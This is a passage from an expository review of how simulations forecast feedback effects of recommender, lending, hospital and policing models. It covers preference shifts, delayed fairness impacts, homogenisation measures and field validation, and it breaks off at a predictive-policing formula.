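One way to rely less on handwritten rules is to learn them from data. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that developers do this before release, to estimate how a new policy would change its users' preferences. They represent preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of the content, and the method works as follows:

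1. The developers collect records of the slates that existing users saw and what they chose from each.
2. They assume a choice model instead of learning one.
3. They train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate the user's current preferences. Nobody knows the true preferences, so the network's estimates pass through the choice model, and training adjusts the network until the choices that users really made come out as likely.
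4. To forecast the effect of a new policy, they take a user's real history, let the new policy produce the next slate, and simulate a choice. They add the slate and the choice to the history and repeat. Many such runs give a range of possible futures for each user.

This method leaves the form of the transition model open, so the network has to learn the pattern of change from the data. RecSim NG instead fits the parameters of a model that the researcher has written down.

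They also needed a way to decide which changes are worrying, since people's tastes shift anyway. As a baseline they used the preferences that a user would develop under random recommendations, which roughly stands for having no recommender at all. This is an attempt to separate induced drift from outside drift for each user. Their measure of the difference is:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the new policy, and sₜ is the user's preferences under the baseline. Each product is the engagement the item would get from a user with those preferences, and E is the average over possible futures. If a viewer's interest in clips would reach 0.9 under the new policy but only 0.4 under random recommendations, each clip the viewer watches adds 0.5 to D. A high D means that the policy is serving people content they would have cared little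 for if the policy had not changed their preferences. Ordinary engagement figures don't show this, because they count engagement the same way whether or not the policy changed the user's preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes followed a rule from earlier research, so they knew the true answer. The network predicted the changes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. One designed only to satisfy current preferences did the same to a lesser degree, while tastes drifted the other way under random recommendations. By the team's measure, the long-run recommender scored 35 per cent worse than the one designed for current preferences, which scored 40 per cent worse than a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences.

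This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule of taste change when one exists and the records reflect it. The experiments involved no real people, so whether it works for them is an open question. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. With real logs, a new policy would create histories unlike any in the training data, so the network would have to extrapolate. The researchers hope that companies' logs will come from enough different policies to make this possible. The choice model must also be roughly right. If people click on the first item in a list out of convenience and the choice model ignores position, the network will register the effect of list order as a change of taste.

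### Loans that satisfy a fairness rule

Feedback in lending works through people's finances. A loan changes the borrower's circumstances and therefore the next application. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one step of this process mathematically. An applicant with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x) (rho). Repayment raises the score by c₊, and default changes it by c₋, a negative number. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is:

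Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The change in a group's mean score is the average of this over everyone in the group, counting zero for those who are refused. The bank picks the most profitable lending policy that its fairness rule allows. One such rule requires equal selection rates, so the bank lends to the same share of each group. Another, known as equality of opportunity, requires equal true positive rates, so the bank lends to the same share of those in each group who would repay.

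In an invented example of the problem, a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits only from people who repay more than 80 per cent of the time. Repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 100, so a loan raises the expected score of anyone who repays more than two thirds of the time. The larger group has 400 people, half of whom repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. The smaller group has 100 people, 10 of whom repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5.

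| Bank's rule | Loans to the smaller group | Change in that group's mean score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 10 | +3.5 | 105 |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | −6.5 | 45 |

Under equal selection rates, the bank lends to half of each group, since turning away most of its good customers in the larger group would cost it even more. Forty more people in the smaller group get loans, but half of them default and their scores drop. The profit-seeking bank avoids this because it stops lending well before loans begin to hurt borrowers on average. Liu and colleagues proved that whenever a similar condition holds, a bank that pursues only profit never lowers a group's mean score. Either fairness rule can raise the mean score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, equal selection rates lower it but equal true positive rates do not.

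Liu and colleagues then applied the model to credit scores from 2003, under several assumptions about profits and score changes, and the results agreed with the theory. The score distributions were real, but they still assumed how a loan would affect a score. The harm becomes less likely if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, because the fairness rule then partly corrects the mistake. They limited the model to one step partly because they expected wider economic changes to outweigh the bank's influence over longer periods.

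A one-step model leaves out what happens when borrowers return with a different score. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes how D'Amour and colleagues used the Google toolkit of the same name to run the lending model for many rounds. Simulated applicants return, their scores rise or fall with each loan, and the bank updates its thresholds. A bank that equalised true positive rates at every step harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-seeking bank did not.

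They also found that a fairness rule can hold in every round but fail when the rounds are combined. Suppose that in the first year 100 people who would repay apply from group A and 10 from group B, and the bank approves half of each. In the second year, 10 such people apply from group A and 100 from group B, and the bank approves 90 per cent of each. An auditor who checks each year separately would find equal approval rates, but over the two years the bank has approved 54 per cent of these applicants from group A and 86 per cent from group B.

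A bank's own records are even less complete, because they show repayment only for people who received a loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that an auditor who checks equality of opportunity on approved applicants alone will always measure a gap of zero, because every reliable person in that sample got a loan and the rate is therefore 100 per cent for both groups. A simulator avoids this problem because the researcher can see which rejected applicants would have repaid, though those outcomes are only as accurate as the assumption used to generate them.

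### A simulator in which applicants give up

Unlike these lending models, *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who react to how the bank has treated their group. Its simulator, Eutopia, contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with starting wealth based on a widely used income dataset. Each person has a fixed loan size and a fixed chance of default. A group applies more often when it is wealthier and when the bank has approved its members, though the effect of each approval fades with time. A group that the bank repeatedly refuses therefore gradually stops applying.

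Palit and colleagues trained a lender for 1,000 episodes and then ran it for 3,000 more, each with 200 rounds of decisions. The rounds do not correspond to any calendar period. The lender's learning method took applicants' reactions into account. The table gives averages over ten runs for three goals, where the wealth gap is the difference between men's and women's mean wealth at the end:

| Lender's goal | Wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's | Profit (millions) |
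|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.50 |
| Profit, with equal true positive rates | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.44 |
| Profit, with equal wealth | 47 | 1.05 | 4.91 |

The wealth gap differed much less between the first two goals than it did between runs, so equality of opportunity made almost no difference. The lender soon treated equally reliable men and women alike, and from then on the rule no longer restrained it. But men started out wealthier and applied more often, and by the end they had filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked early and then fell to 1.8 per cent. Aiming for equal wealth nearly closed the gap but reduced profit by about a third.

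The learning method mattered as much as the goal. A standard reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error but does not account for applicants' reactions, ended up approving almost everyone in all but one setting. It made far less profit and left a wealth gap above 3,000.

Palit and colleagues present the failure of equal opportunity as the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues found, but the cause is different. In Eutopia a borrower who defaults loses nothing, so a loan can never make anyone poorer, and the harm that Liu and colleagues described cannot occur. Women fall behind because they receive too few loans, whereas the disadvantaged group in the one-step model suffers because it receives too many loans that its members cannot repay. A bank that pursues only profit is harmless in the one-step model and in D'Amour and colleagues' longer version, but in Eutopia it is about as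 bad as the equal-opportunity lender.

One mechanism calls for more cautious lending to the disadvantaged group and the other for more lending to it. A real bank would therefore need to know which is stronger among its own customers, and neither simulation can determine that. Palit and colleagues describe Eutopia as a place to compare lending algorithms, not a universal recipe for fairness.

### Hospital models that change their own records

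In medicine, a successful prediction can make the next one worse. Vaid and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two health systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission.

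Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results die without extra treatment. A model flags them, doctors act on three quarters of the alarms, and the treatment prevents half of the deaths among the patients who receive it. Then 25 patients die (40 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5)), and the hospital's records now link the pattern to a 25 per cent risk. A model retrained on those records will underestimate the risk to such patients without treatment. The better the first model works, the more misleading the records become as training data. If doctors acted on every alarm and the treatment always worked, the records would show no deaths among these patients, and the new model would predict no risk for them.

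Vaid and colleagues simulated this at various levels of adherence (how often doctors act on an alarm) and effectiveness (how often acting helps). They set each model to catch 90 per cent of the bad outcomes and measured its specificity, the share of the remaining patients whom it correctly leaves unflagged. A loss of specificity means more false alarms. They considered three situations:

- A hospital uses a model that predicts death and then retrains it once. The model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity.
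- A hospital uses a model for kidney injury and later builds a new one for death. The new model lost between 8 and 15 per cent, because preventing kidney injury had also prevented some deaths.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by between 1 and 28 per cent, since acting on one prediction changes the outcome that the other is trying to predict.

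The patients and their records were real, but the doctors' responses and the effects of treatment were simulated, which is why the ranges are wide. As Vaid and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital rarely knows in advance how often its doctors will follow a model or how much good that will do. It therefore can't tell whether to expect a loss near 9 per cent or near 39. The simulation also covers only one round of retraining, and Vaid and colleagues don't say how many months that would take. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because a loss requires only that doctors sometimes act on alarms and that acting sometimes helps.

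Replaying recorded data would lead to the opposite advice about retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a test of a model that predicted which patients would be admitted, run on recorded emergency visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. Retraining every six months raised the score to 0.893. A live hospital would have both drift from outside the model and drift caused by the model itself. This test had only the first kind, because the model never influenced anyone's care, and retraining on newer data helped. Retraining hurt in the closed-loop simulation, where the model caused the drift.

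Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and they suggest that hospitals record when a prediction has influenced a patient's care. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they also warn that data from such patients may be unsuitable for training further models. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a further recommendation that developers simulate their updating strategy separately for each hospital where they plan to use a model. This makes sense because the results depend heavily on local adherence and effectiveness.

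*Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites the simulation alongside a study that followed four real models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records. Those models also got worse over time, but the cause was a change in the patients that the models did not bring about, so the study does not confirm the simulated feedback loop.

### When a static test is enough

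In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) found that feedback often doesn't overturn the results of simpler tests. If it often did, developers would need a closed-loop simulation for almost every decision. The researchers built RecLab, a simulator with several environments, and compared eleven recommenders in six of them.

They first scored each recommender on a fixed set of ratings, as in replay, measuring the error in its predicted ratings and how well it ranked the items that a user liked. Then they ran the recommenders in a closed loop, retraining them as new ratings came in, and recorded how highly the simulated users rated the recommended items. In all six environments, the recommenders that did well on the fixed data also tended to do well in the closed loop. Past a certain point, though, better scores on the fixed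 data brought only small gains in users' ratings.

This result is useful to a company choosing among recommenders, but two features of the design favour the static test. First, Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings at random from all pairs of users and items, to remove one source of error and study the others. A company's logs, however, mostly cover items its old recommender offered. Second, users' tastes change in only one of the six environments. In the other five, including one borrowed from Chaney and colleagues, the recommender can affect which data it collects but not what people like.

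The exceptions were clearest in the environment with changing tastes, where a user's interest in a topic grows whenever the recommender offers it, interest in other topics shrinks, and too much of one topic causes boredom. A simple recommender that offers everyone the items with the highest average ratings scored about as badly as random guessing on the fixed data. In the closed loop, it did much better than random and improved over time. It kept offering the same few topics until users came to like them. Average interest in each topic started at around 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and by the end it had passed 4.5 for two topics. The same taste changes hurt a neural recommender called CF-NADE, which did worse than expected from its scores on the fixed data.

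Another recommender, AutoRec, was misjudged because it improved with new data, not because of taste. It started out barely better than random but quickly caught up with the best recommenders once it could learn from ratings of its own recommendations.

Krauth and colleagues caution that success in a simulation does not show that a recommender will succeed on a real platform. They consider failure more informative, because a recommender that performs poorly with simple simulated users probably needs more work.

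Their comparison is also narrower than the other forecasts because it covers only which recommender earns the highest ratings. A high average rating can mean either that the recommender found what users liked or that it changed what they liked. When Krauth and colleagues reran the popularity recommender with the same users but kept their tastes fixed, its advantage over random recommendations disappeared, which showed that the advantage had depended on changes in taste.

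## Why do simulations of the same question disagree?

The lending simulations gave opposite advice because they contained different mechanisms. Simulations of homogenisation, in which recommenders make people's consumption more alike, also seem to contradict one another. In some, the recommender causes homogenisation, while in others users narrow their own choices and the recommender widens them again. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a comparison in which one recommender concentrated sales on fewer items and another spread them across more. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers measure, how their simulated users behave and which parameters they choose.

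### Chaney and colleagues' simulation

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, asked what happens when a recommender learns from behaviour that it has already influenced. They simulated 100 users for 100 rounds and added ten new items in each round. Every user has fixed tastes, and the match between those tastes and an item's attributes determines the item's utility, or how much the user would benefit from it. Users know about 98 per cent of this utility in advance. In each round, a user takes the unused item with the highest value of:

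known utility × rank^(−0.8)

Rank is the item's place in the recommended list. The second factor is about 0.16 for the tenth item, so users pick that item over the first item only if it is more than six times as useful to them.

Four of the six recommenders learn from behaviour, using overall popularity, items' attributes, the choices of a user's social contacts, or patterns in who chose what (matrix factorisation). The other two are included for comparison. One ranks items at random, and the other, which Chaney and colleagues call "ideal", ranks them by their true utility. In one version of the experiment, the recommenders train once, after 50 rounds, while in the other they start after ten rounds and retrain every round after that.

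To measure homogenisation, the researchers paired each user with the person the recommender ranked as most similar. They calculated the pair's Jaccard index, the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. If two users have chosen 50 items each and share 10 of them, the index is 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the index the same pair would have under ideal recommendations. A positive result means the recommender made the pair's choices more alike than their tastes justify.

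When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap between users above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility tended to be more homogenised. Users' tastes stayed fixed throughout, so only their behaviour became more similar.

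### One changed line

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) needed months of trial and error to reproduce these results in *Simulation as Experiment*, even though the original paper described its methods in detail. At first they wrongly assumed that Chaney and colleagues had paired users by their true tastes. The assumption was reasonable because true tastes never change in this simulation, so the pairs would stay the same throughout and for every recommender, whereas a recommender's estimates of those tastes change each time it retrains.

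The two versions of the code differed by one line out of hundreds. With the original pairing, all the other recommenders made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. With pairing by true tastes, matrix factorisation and the attribute-based recommender made users less alike than the ideal one did.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben love football and Cara loves cooking, but the recommender wrongly classifies Ann and Cara as similar users.

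| Pair | Jaccard index with the recommender | Jaccard index with ideal recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Cara (similar according to the recommender) | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Ann and Ben (similar in fact) | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Both ways of pairing people are valid, but they measure different things. The recommender offers Ann and Cara much the same items, so pairing by its estimates picks out the people it has pushed together. If people are paired by their true tastes instead, the pairs are those a perfect recommender would also push together. By that measure, a recommender that doesn't detect that Ann and Ben both like football seems to preserve their individuality, when it is just serving them badly.

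The replication does not affect another of the original results. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which requires no estimate of their tastes, and found that all the recommenders that learn from behaviour still raised overlap above the ideal level. The popularity recommender raised it most and the attribute-based one least. A recommender can therefore make users more alike overall while making those who really do share tastes less alike.

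### Different measures under one name

Other researchers have used measures even further removed from similarity between users. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a single user and measured how far that user's interests moved from where they began. With only one user, the simulation could not show whether people become more alike, but it did show that the user's interests became extreme fastest when the recommender had exact information about what the user liked or how quickly each interest would grow.

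In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) compared men and women as groups. They started with a million film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, then added recommended films to everyone's records over 20 rounds. The mix of genres in the women's records became much closer to the men's. It moved towards the population average, which mostly reflected the men's records because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings. But men and women could end up with the same share of comedies without any two people having watched the same comedy. Mansoury and colleagues also note that the change is in the system's records of taste, not in taste itself.

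In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) found that a recommender's effect on diversity depended on how they measured it. They simulated users who each pick 20 of 200 items, arranged in a ring by similarity. An item's value has a part common to all users and a part specific to each user. Trying an item teaches users about its neighbours, and the recommender shows them the common part of every item's value. Without a recommender, users kept choosing items closer and closer to their previous choice. The recommender widened each user's range but also steered users toward the same items, so the overlap between users was highest with recommendations and lowest without them.

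*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) distinguishes between-user diversity, which is the variation in users' average genre, from within-user diversity, which is the spread of genres that one person consumes. In its simulation of 1,000 users, recommenders based on past consumption greatly reduced between-user diversity but barely affected within-user diversity.

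The results conflict less once the measures are sorted this way. Researchers who compared users with one another across the whole population mostly found that recommenders made users more alike. One exception is Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation of Amazon shopping, in which two recommenders made customers less alike when customers followed them often, while others made customers much more alike. The simulations disagree more clearly about the range of a single person's choices, which recommenders widened in Aridor and colleagues' model but hardly changed in Anwar and colleagues'.

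### Different assumptions about behaviour

Part of that disagreement may come from the information the recommender has. In Aridor and colleagues' model, it has the exact value of the common part of every item's worth to users. Anwar and colleagues tested a similar recommender, which showed users each item's true quality, and it also widened the range of items each user consumed. Their more ordinary recommenders had to infer quality from past consumption. Since most users had mainstream tastes, mainstream items collected the most views, and these recommenders steered everyone towards them. This explanation is tentative because the two models differ in many other ways, a problem Winecoff and colleagues warn about in such comparisons.

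The user model matters at least as much. In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, users narrow their own choices because liking one item leads them to expect to like its neighbours. When the researchers set the similarity between neighbouring items' values to zero, the narrowing disappeared and the recommender no longer affected the range of a person's choices. Users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation do not learn in this way, so it cannot show this kind of narrowing. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user's interest in an item changes with every click or refusal, and interests drift to extremes even under random recommendations, though more slowly. Each team's explanation of the problem therefore depends largely on which mechanisms it built into its model, and where.

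Even mathematically proven results depend on assumptions about users. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) gives simulated users a confirmation bias and proves that recommendations must then become less diverse and users more alike. This is inevitable for users who follow that rule, but real people may also get bored or look for something new. Smaller assumptions can also change the results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which changing only the choice model significantly altered the predicted diversity.

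### Slow changes and short records

Researchers who agree on the measure and the user model can still make very different forecasts if they choose different parameters. In the simplified chocolate-and-kale example, satisfaction moves 1 per cent of the remaining distance each week. If this weekly rate is r, engagement in week n is 5(1 − r)ⁿ for chocolate and 8 − 4(1 − r)ⁿ for kale. The two are equal when (1 − r)ⁿ = 8/9, which for small r happens after about 0.118/r weeks.

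| Weekly rate | Fall in chocolate engagement over a four-week trial | Week in which kale overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 118 |

A company with a one-year horizon should choose kale in the first case and chocolate in the second. To tell which case it is in, it has to distinguish a fall of 4 per cent from a fall of 0.4 per cent, which is hard because people's viewing varies a great deal from week to week. Suppose that each viewer's weekly engagement has a standard deviation as large as its average and that the weeks are independent. If the company compares the first and last weeks, it needs about 5,000 viewers for a 4 per cent fall to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for telling an effect from noise. For a 0.4 per cent fall it needs about 500,000, because an effect one tenth the size requires a hundred times as many viewers.

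Even 500,000 viewers would not give a useful forecast in the slow case. The margin of error would run from no fall to a 0.8 per cent fall, so kale might overtake as early as week 59 or never. A longer trial helps far more than a larger one. Over a year, the slow rate produces a 5 per cent fall, which a trial with about 3,100 viewers could detect. But a company that could wait a year for live data would need a simulation less.

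Short records also leave the shape of the change uncertain. Suppose satisfaction on chocolate starts to fall just as fast as in the 1 per cent case but levels off at 0.46, while satisfaction on kale levels off at 0.54. After four weeks, chocolate engagement is down 3.3 per cent instead of 3.9, a difference too small for a trial with 5,000 viewers to detect. But kale now never overtakes chocolate, because chocolate settles at 4.6 units a week and kale at 4.3. Two teams could therefore fit their simulators well to the same trial and still disagree about the second year.

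### Users who respond to the policy itself

Longer records would solve the problem only if people went on behaving as they had under the old policy. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to economic forecasting in 1976, and it became known as the Lucas critique. For example, past records might show that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. But a government that deliberately allows more inflation may not get lower unemployment, because workers and employers come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly.

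Simulations of recommenders have the same problem. Chaney and colleagues based their rule for how attention falls with rank on observed click rates, and they report that other versions of the rule gave similar results. But in every version, users pay as much attention to the top of a random list as to the top of an ideal one. Real people would probably stop consulting a list that never contained anything they liked. In a simulator fitted to records from a good recommender, users would trust a bad one just as much, so the simulator would exaggerate the bad one's influence.

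Anwar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by simulating users who first learn from experience how much weight to give recommendations. When the researchers pushed one recommender further towards niche items, users began to ignore it and consumed much as they would have without any recommender. Lucas's critique is a reason to use models of this kind, which derive behaviour from goals and expectations that should survive a change of policy. Building them for recommenders would require new data. Aridor and colleagues suggest that companies collect information on what users believe about items they have not tried, since clicks alone do not show what people would have chosen without a recommendation.

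In their work on chocolate and kale, Mladenov and colleagues point out that a recommender usually keeps only a simplified summary of each user's history. Its estimate of a new policy's value can then be wrong, because the new policy changes how users' hidden states develop and the old data do not reflect that change. More data from the old policy cannot fully correct this error, which they attribute to the model and distinguish from sampling error.

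### Shared code and a common baseline

Some disagreements come from the code and are easier to prevent. Chaney and colleagues found that their random recommender gained an unfair early advantage unless the program broke ties between equally ranked items at random. Published descriptions often omit such details, and few readers would think to ask about them.

The Princeton group behind the replication built a shared tool to reduce such problems. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, reviewed 15 simulation studies of recommenders, online sharing and opinion, and found that 12 used software written from scratch and that there was very little consistency in the measures. T-RECS supplies ready-made users, items, recommenders and measures, which researchers can replace one at a time. The group reproduced Chaney and colleagues' main pattern using the original pairing and only the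 published description, although the curves did not match exactly.

With open code, researchers could have found the pairing rule in minutes instead of months, but they would still have had to choose between two legitimate pairings. Winecoff and colleagues therefore propose that researchers agree on a few core measures and report them alongside any new ones. There is some evidence that this works. Aridor and colleagues also calculated a Jaccard index between users, and on that measure their result agreed with that of Chaney and colleagues, even though their models were very different.

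Running the simulation without a recommender is another safeguard that takes little extra work. In Aridor and colleagues' simulation, users narrowed their choices most when they had no recommendations. Without that comparison, a researcher could have blamed the recommender for narrowing that it was reducing. Mansoury and colleagues had no such run, and their simulated users could add only recommended films to their records. However, a run without recommendations still depends on the user model, because someone has to decide what people would choose on their own, and real platforms have few records of that.

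### Testing many settings at once

When nobody knows the right parameters, researchers can try many. Ekstrand recommends rerunning a simulation under a range of assumptions and treating a result as highly tentative if modest changes to those assumptions alter it substantially. By that standard, Chaney and colleagues' result for paired users is tentative.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) automates this approach for long-run fairness. A developer lists the design options, such as the bank's lending rule, and the uncertain facts about the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. FairSense simulates each combination many times, then fits a regression to find which settings account for the differences in outcome. It can also run only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. In the lending case, 135 of the 768 combinations gave nearly the same ranking as the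 full set, in 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

In that case, She and colleagues measured long-run unfairness by the gap in approval rates. Whether the bank pursued only profit or also equalised true positive rates explained 77 per cent of the variation in that gap. In a model of crime forecasting, 69 per cent of the variation depended on how much crime the police discover outside the predicted hotspots, and only 5 per cent on how much they discover inside them. A developer would learn from this which quantity to measure before release. Applied to chocolate and kale, the same method would show that the weekly rate matters most, but not what that rate is.

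These percentages depend partly on the ranges that the researchers chose. They varied the discovery rate from 0.2 to 0.5 outside hotspots but only from 0.8 to 1 inside them, and a setting that varies more can affect the results more. The unequal ranges probably don't explain the whole difference, because after a rough correction for them, discovery outside hotspots is still about seven times as important as discovery inside them.

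The method also cannot show the effect of a mechanism that is missing from the model. FairSense's lending settings cover how much scores change after a repayment or a default, but none of them lets applicants give up after their group has been refused too often, as they do in Palit and colleagues' Eutopia. A bank that pursued only profit left a large gap in wealth in Eutopia but was the fairer option in FairSense, and sampling ten times as many combinations of settings would not have changed the FairSense result. FairSense notes that its finding agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier analysis of lending, but this is weak confirmation because its model is partly built from that analysis and uses the same credit data. The paper does not check its simulations against real outcomes.

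### Showing that something is possible

Disagreement matters less if a simulation is meant only to show that something can happen. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation, from around 1970. Households of two groups live on a grid, and each moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if every household would be content as a local minority, the moves can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model barely resembles a real housing market. Winecoff and colleagues explain that its strength is its simplicity, because it shows that one preference held by individuals is enough to produce segregation. It does not show how much of the segregation in any actual city arose this way.

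Chaney and colleagues' simulation supports a claim of the same kind: repeated retraining can make people's behaviour more alike than their tastes justify, even if those tastes never change. A simulation without this effect would not refute the claim, but it would help establish when the effect occurs. Such demonstrations are more interesting the less they assume. Schelling's result is surprising because mild preferences lead to strong segregation, while it is less surprising that interests become extreme in a model where clicks reinforce them.

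A simulation used for forecasting needs evidence that it behaves like the real system, which Winecoff and colleagues illustrate with a physical model. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working replica of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and calibrated its pumps with measurements from the bay. The tests indicated that the dam would not improve the city's water supply and would do severe ecological damage. Engineers could rely on the replica for that decision because its water moved like the water in the bay. A company that wants to forecast how much its new recommender will homogenise its users needs similar evidence for its simulator, including measurements of how those users respond over time.

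## Have the predictions matched what happened in live systems?

Checking a simulated forecast requires running the real system and measuring the same outcome. The lending and hospital simulations did not include that step, but field results from shops, streaming services, video platforms and police departments can be compared with simulations. In retail, a simulation correctly predicted the direction of an effect that a two-week experiment later found. In policing, the simulations and the field trial measured outcomes too different for either to confirm or refute the other. None of these comparisons tests a forecast of gradual change over many months, which is the test that feedback loops require. OpenAI has checked forecasts from replayed conversations against its models' later behaviour, but replay leaves out users' reactions.

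### Sales diversity

Many online shops recommend what similar customers have bought. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, asked whether such recommenders lead people towards niche products or towards hits. In the simplest version of their model, a shop sells two products, white and black, and a shopper left alone picks white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the shopper follows the recommendation with probability r. The chance that the next sale is white is therefore:

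- p(1 − r) + r while white leads
- p(1 − r) while white trails

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, these chances are 0.85 and 0.35. If white stays ahead, its share of sales approaches 0.85, well above the 0.7 it would reach if shoppers chose by themselves. But a few early sales of black can put black ahead for good, and then white's share approaches 0.35. Starting from equal sales, white ends up ahead about 73 per cent of the time.

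Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products on a map of tastes, where people prefer the products nearest to them. At first each consumer knows of only about six products. A recommendation makes the consumer aware of a product and, for that one purchase, more likely to choose it. The consumers shopped for 200 rounds without recommendations and 200 rounds with them, and the table gives averages over 1,000 runs:

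| Recommender | Gini coefficient of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Standard | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Standard, but marking down popular products | 0.74 | 1.83 |

Even the recommender that penalized popular products made sales slightly more concentrated. Each person bought a wider range, but the products they discovered were ones that many others were already buying.

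In August 2013, four years after the forecast appeared, a large North American retailer tested recommendations on its Canadian website. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed two weeks of data on 1.14 million visitors and 82,290 products. The experiment randomly assigned visitors to three groups. About three quarters of visitors saw no recommendations. Of the other two groups, one saw a panel of products that people had viewed along with the item on the page, and the other saw a panel of products that people had purchased along with it.

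Both kinds of recommendation made total sales more concentrated, and those based on purchases had the larger effect. They raised the top subcategory's share of purchases from 2.2 to 5.6 per cent, and the top five's share from 10.0 to 14.5 per cent. The Gini coefficient rose in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, although the rise was statistically significant in only seven. In toys, for example, it went from 0.71 to 0.81. The range of products each person bought did not change consistently. Customers bought more of everything, but sales of popular products grew more than sales of niche ones.

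The simulation therefore got the direction right for total sales, and it had also shown that individual and total diversity need not move together. A correct forecast is stronger evidence than a model fitted to the result afterwards. But of the four earlier simulation studies that Lee and Hosanagar list, one predicted more diverse sales, one predicted less diverse sales, and two found that the answer depended on the algorithm, so at least one forecast was likely to match the result.

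The size of the effect is harder to compare. Fleder and Hosanagar adjusted their model so that sales without recommendations were about as concentrated as in published estimates for clothing, music and books. They did not fit it to this retailer, and a Gini coefficient for 50 products is not directly comparable to one for hundreds of subcategories.

The experiment also tested very little of the feedback loop. The retailer recalculated its recommendations every three days, but it used records from the whole website going back to 60 days before the experiment. Most of those records came from before the experiment or from visitors who saw no recommendations. The extra concentration was therefore mainly the immediate effect of showing people popular products. In the two-product model, concentration grows as the recommender learns from behavior it has influenced, but a two-week trial in which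 most visitors saw no recommendations could hardly show whether the same would happen on the retailer's website.

A later experiment at Spotify seems at first to contradict the retail result, in which total diversity fell. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz) reports that one group of users received podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while another received the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and background. Personalised recommendations made each user's podcast listening less diverse but total listening more diverse.

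The baselines explain much of the difference. The retailer compared recommendations with none, while Spotify compared them with a kind of best-seller list. Fleder and Hosanagar had also simulated the comparison with a best-seller list. A list of the five best sellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either recommender, so they predicted that replacing such a list with personal recommendations would spread sales more widely. Their simulation agrees with both experiments on total diversity.

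Holtz also found signs that the recommendations changed what people streamed in parts of the app outside the experiment. This matters because a feedback loop can build up only if an influence on one choice carries over to later ones.

### Predictive policing

PredPol is a program that forecasts where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. It divides a city into small cells and estimates the rate of crime in each, treating crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks:

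λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

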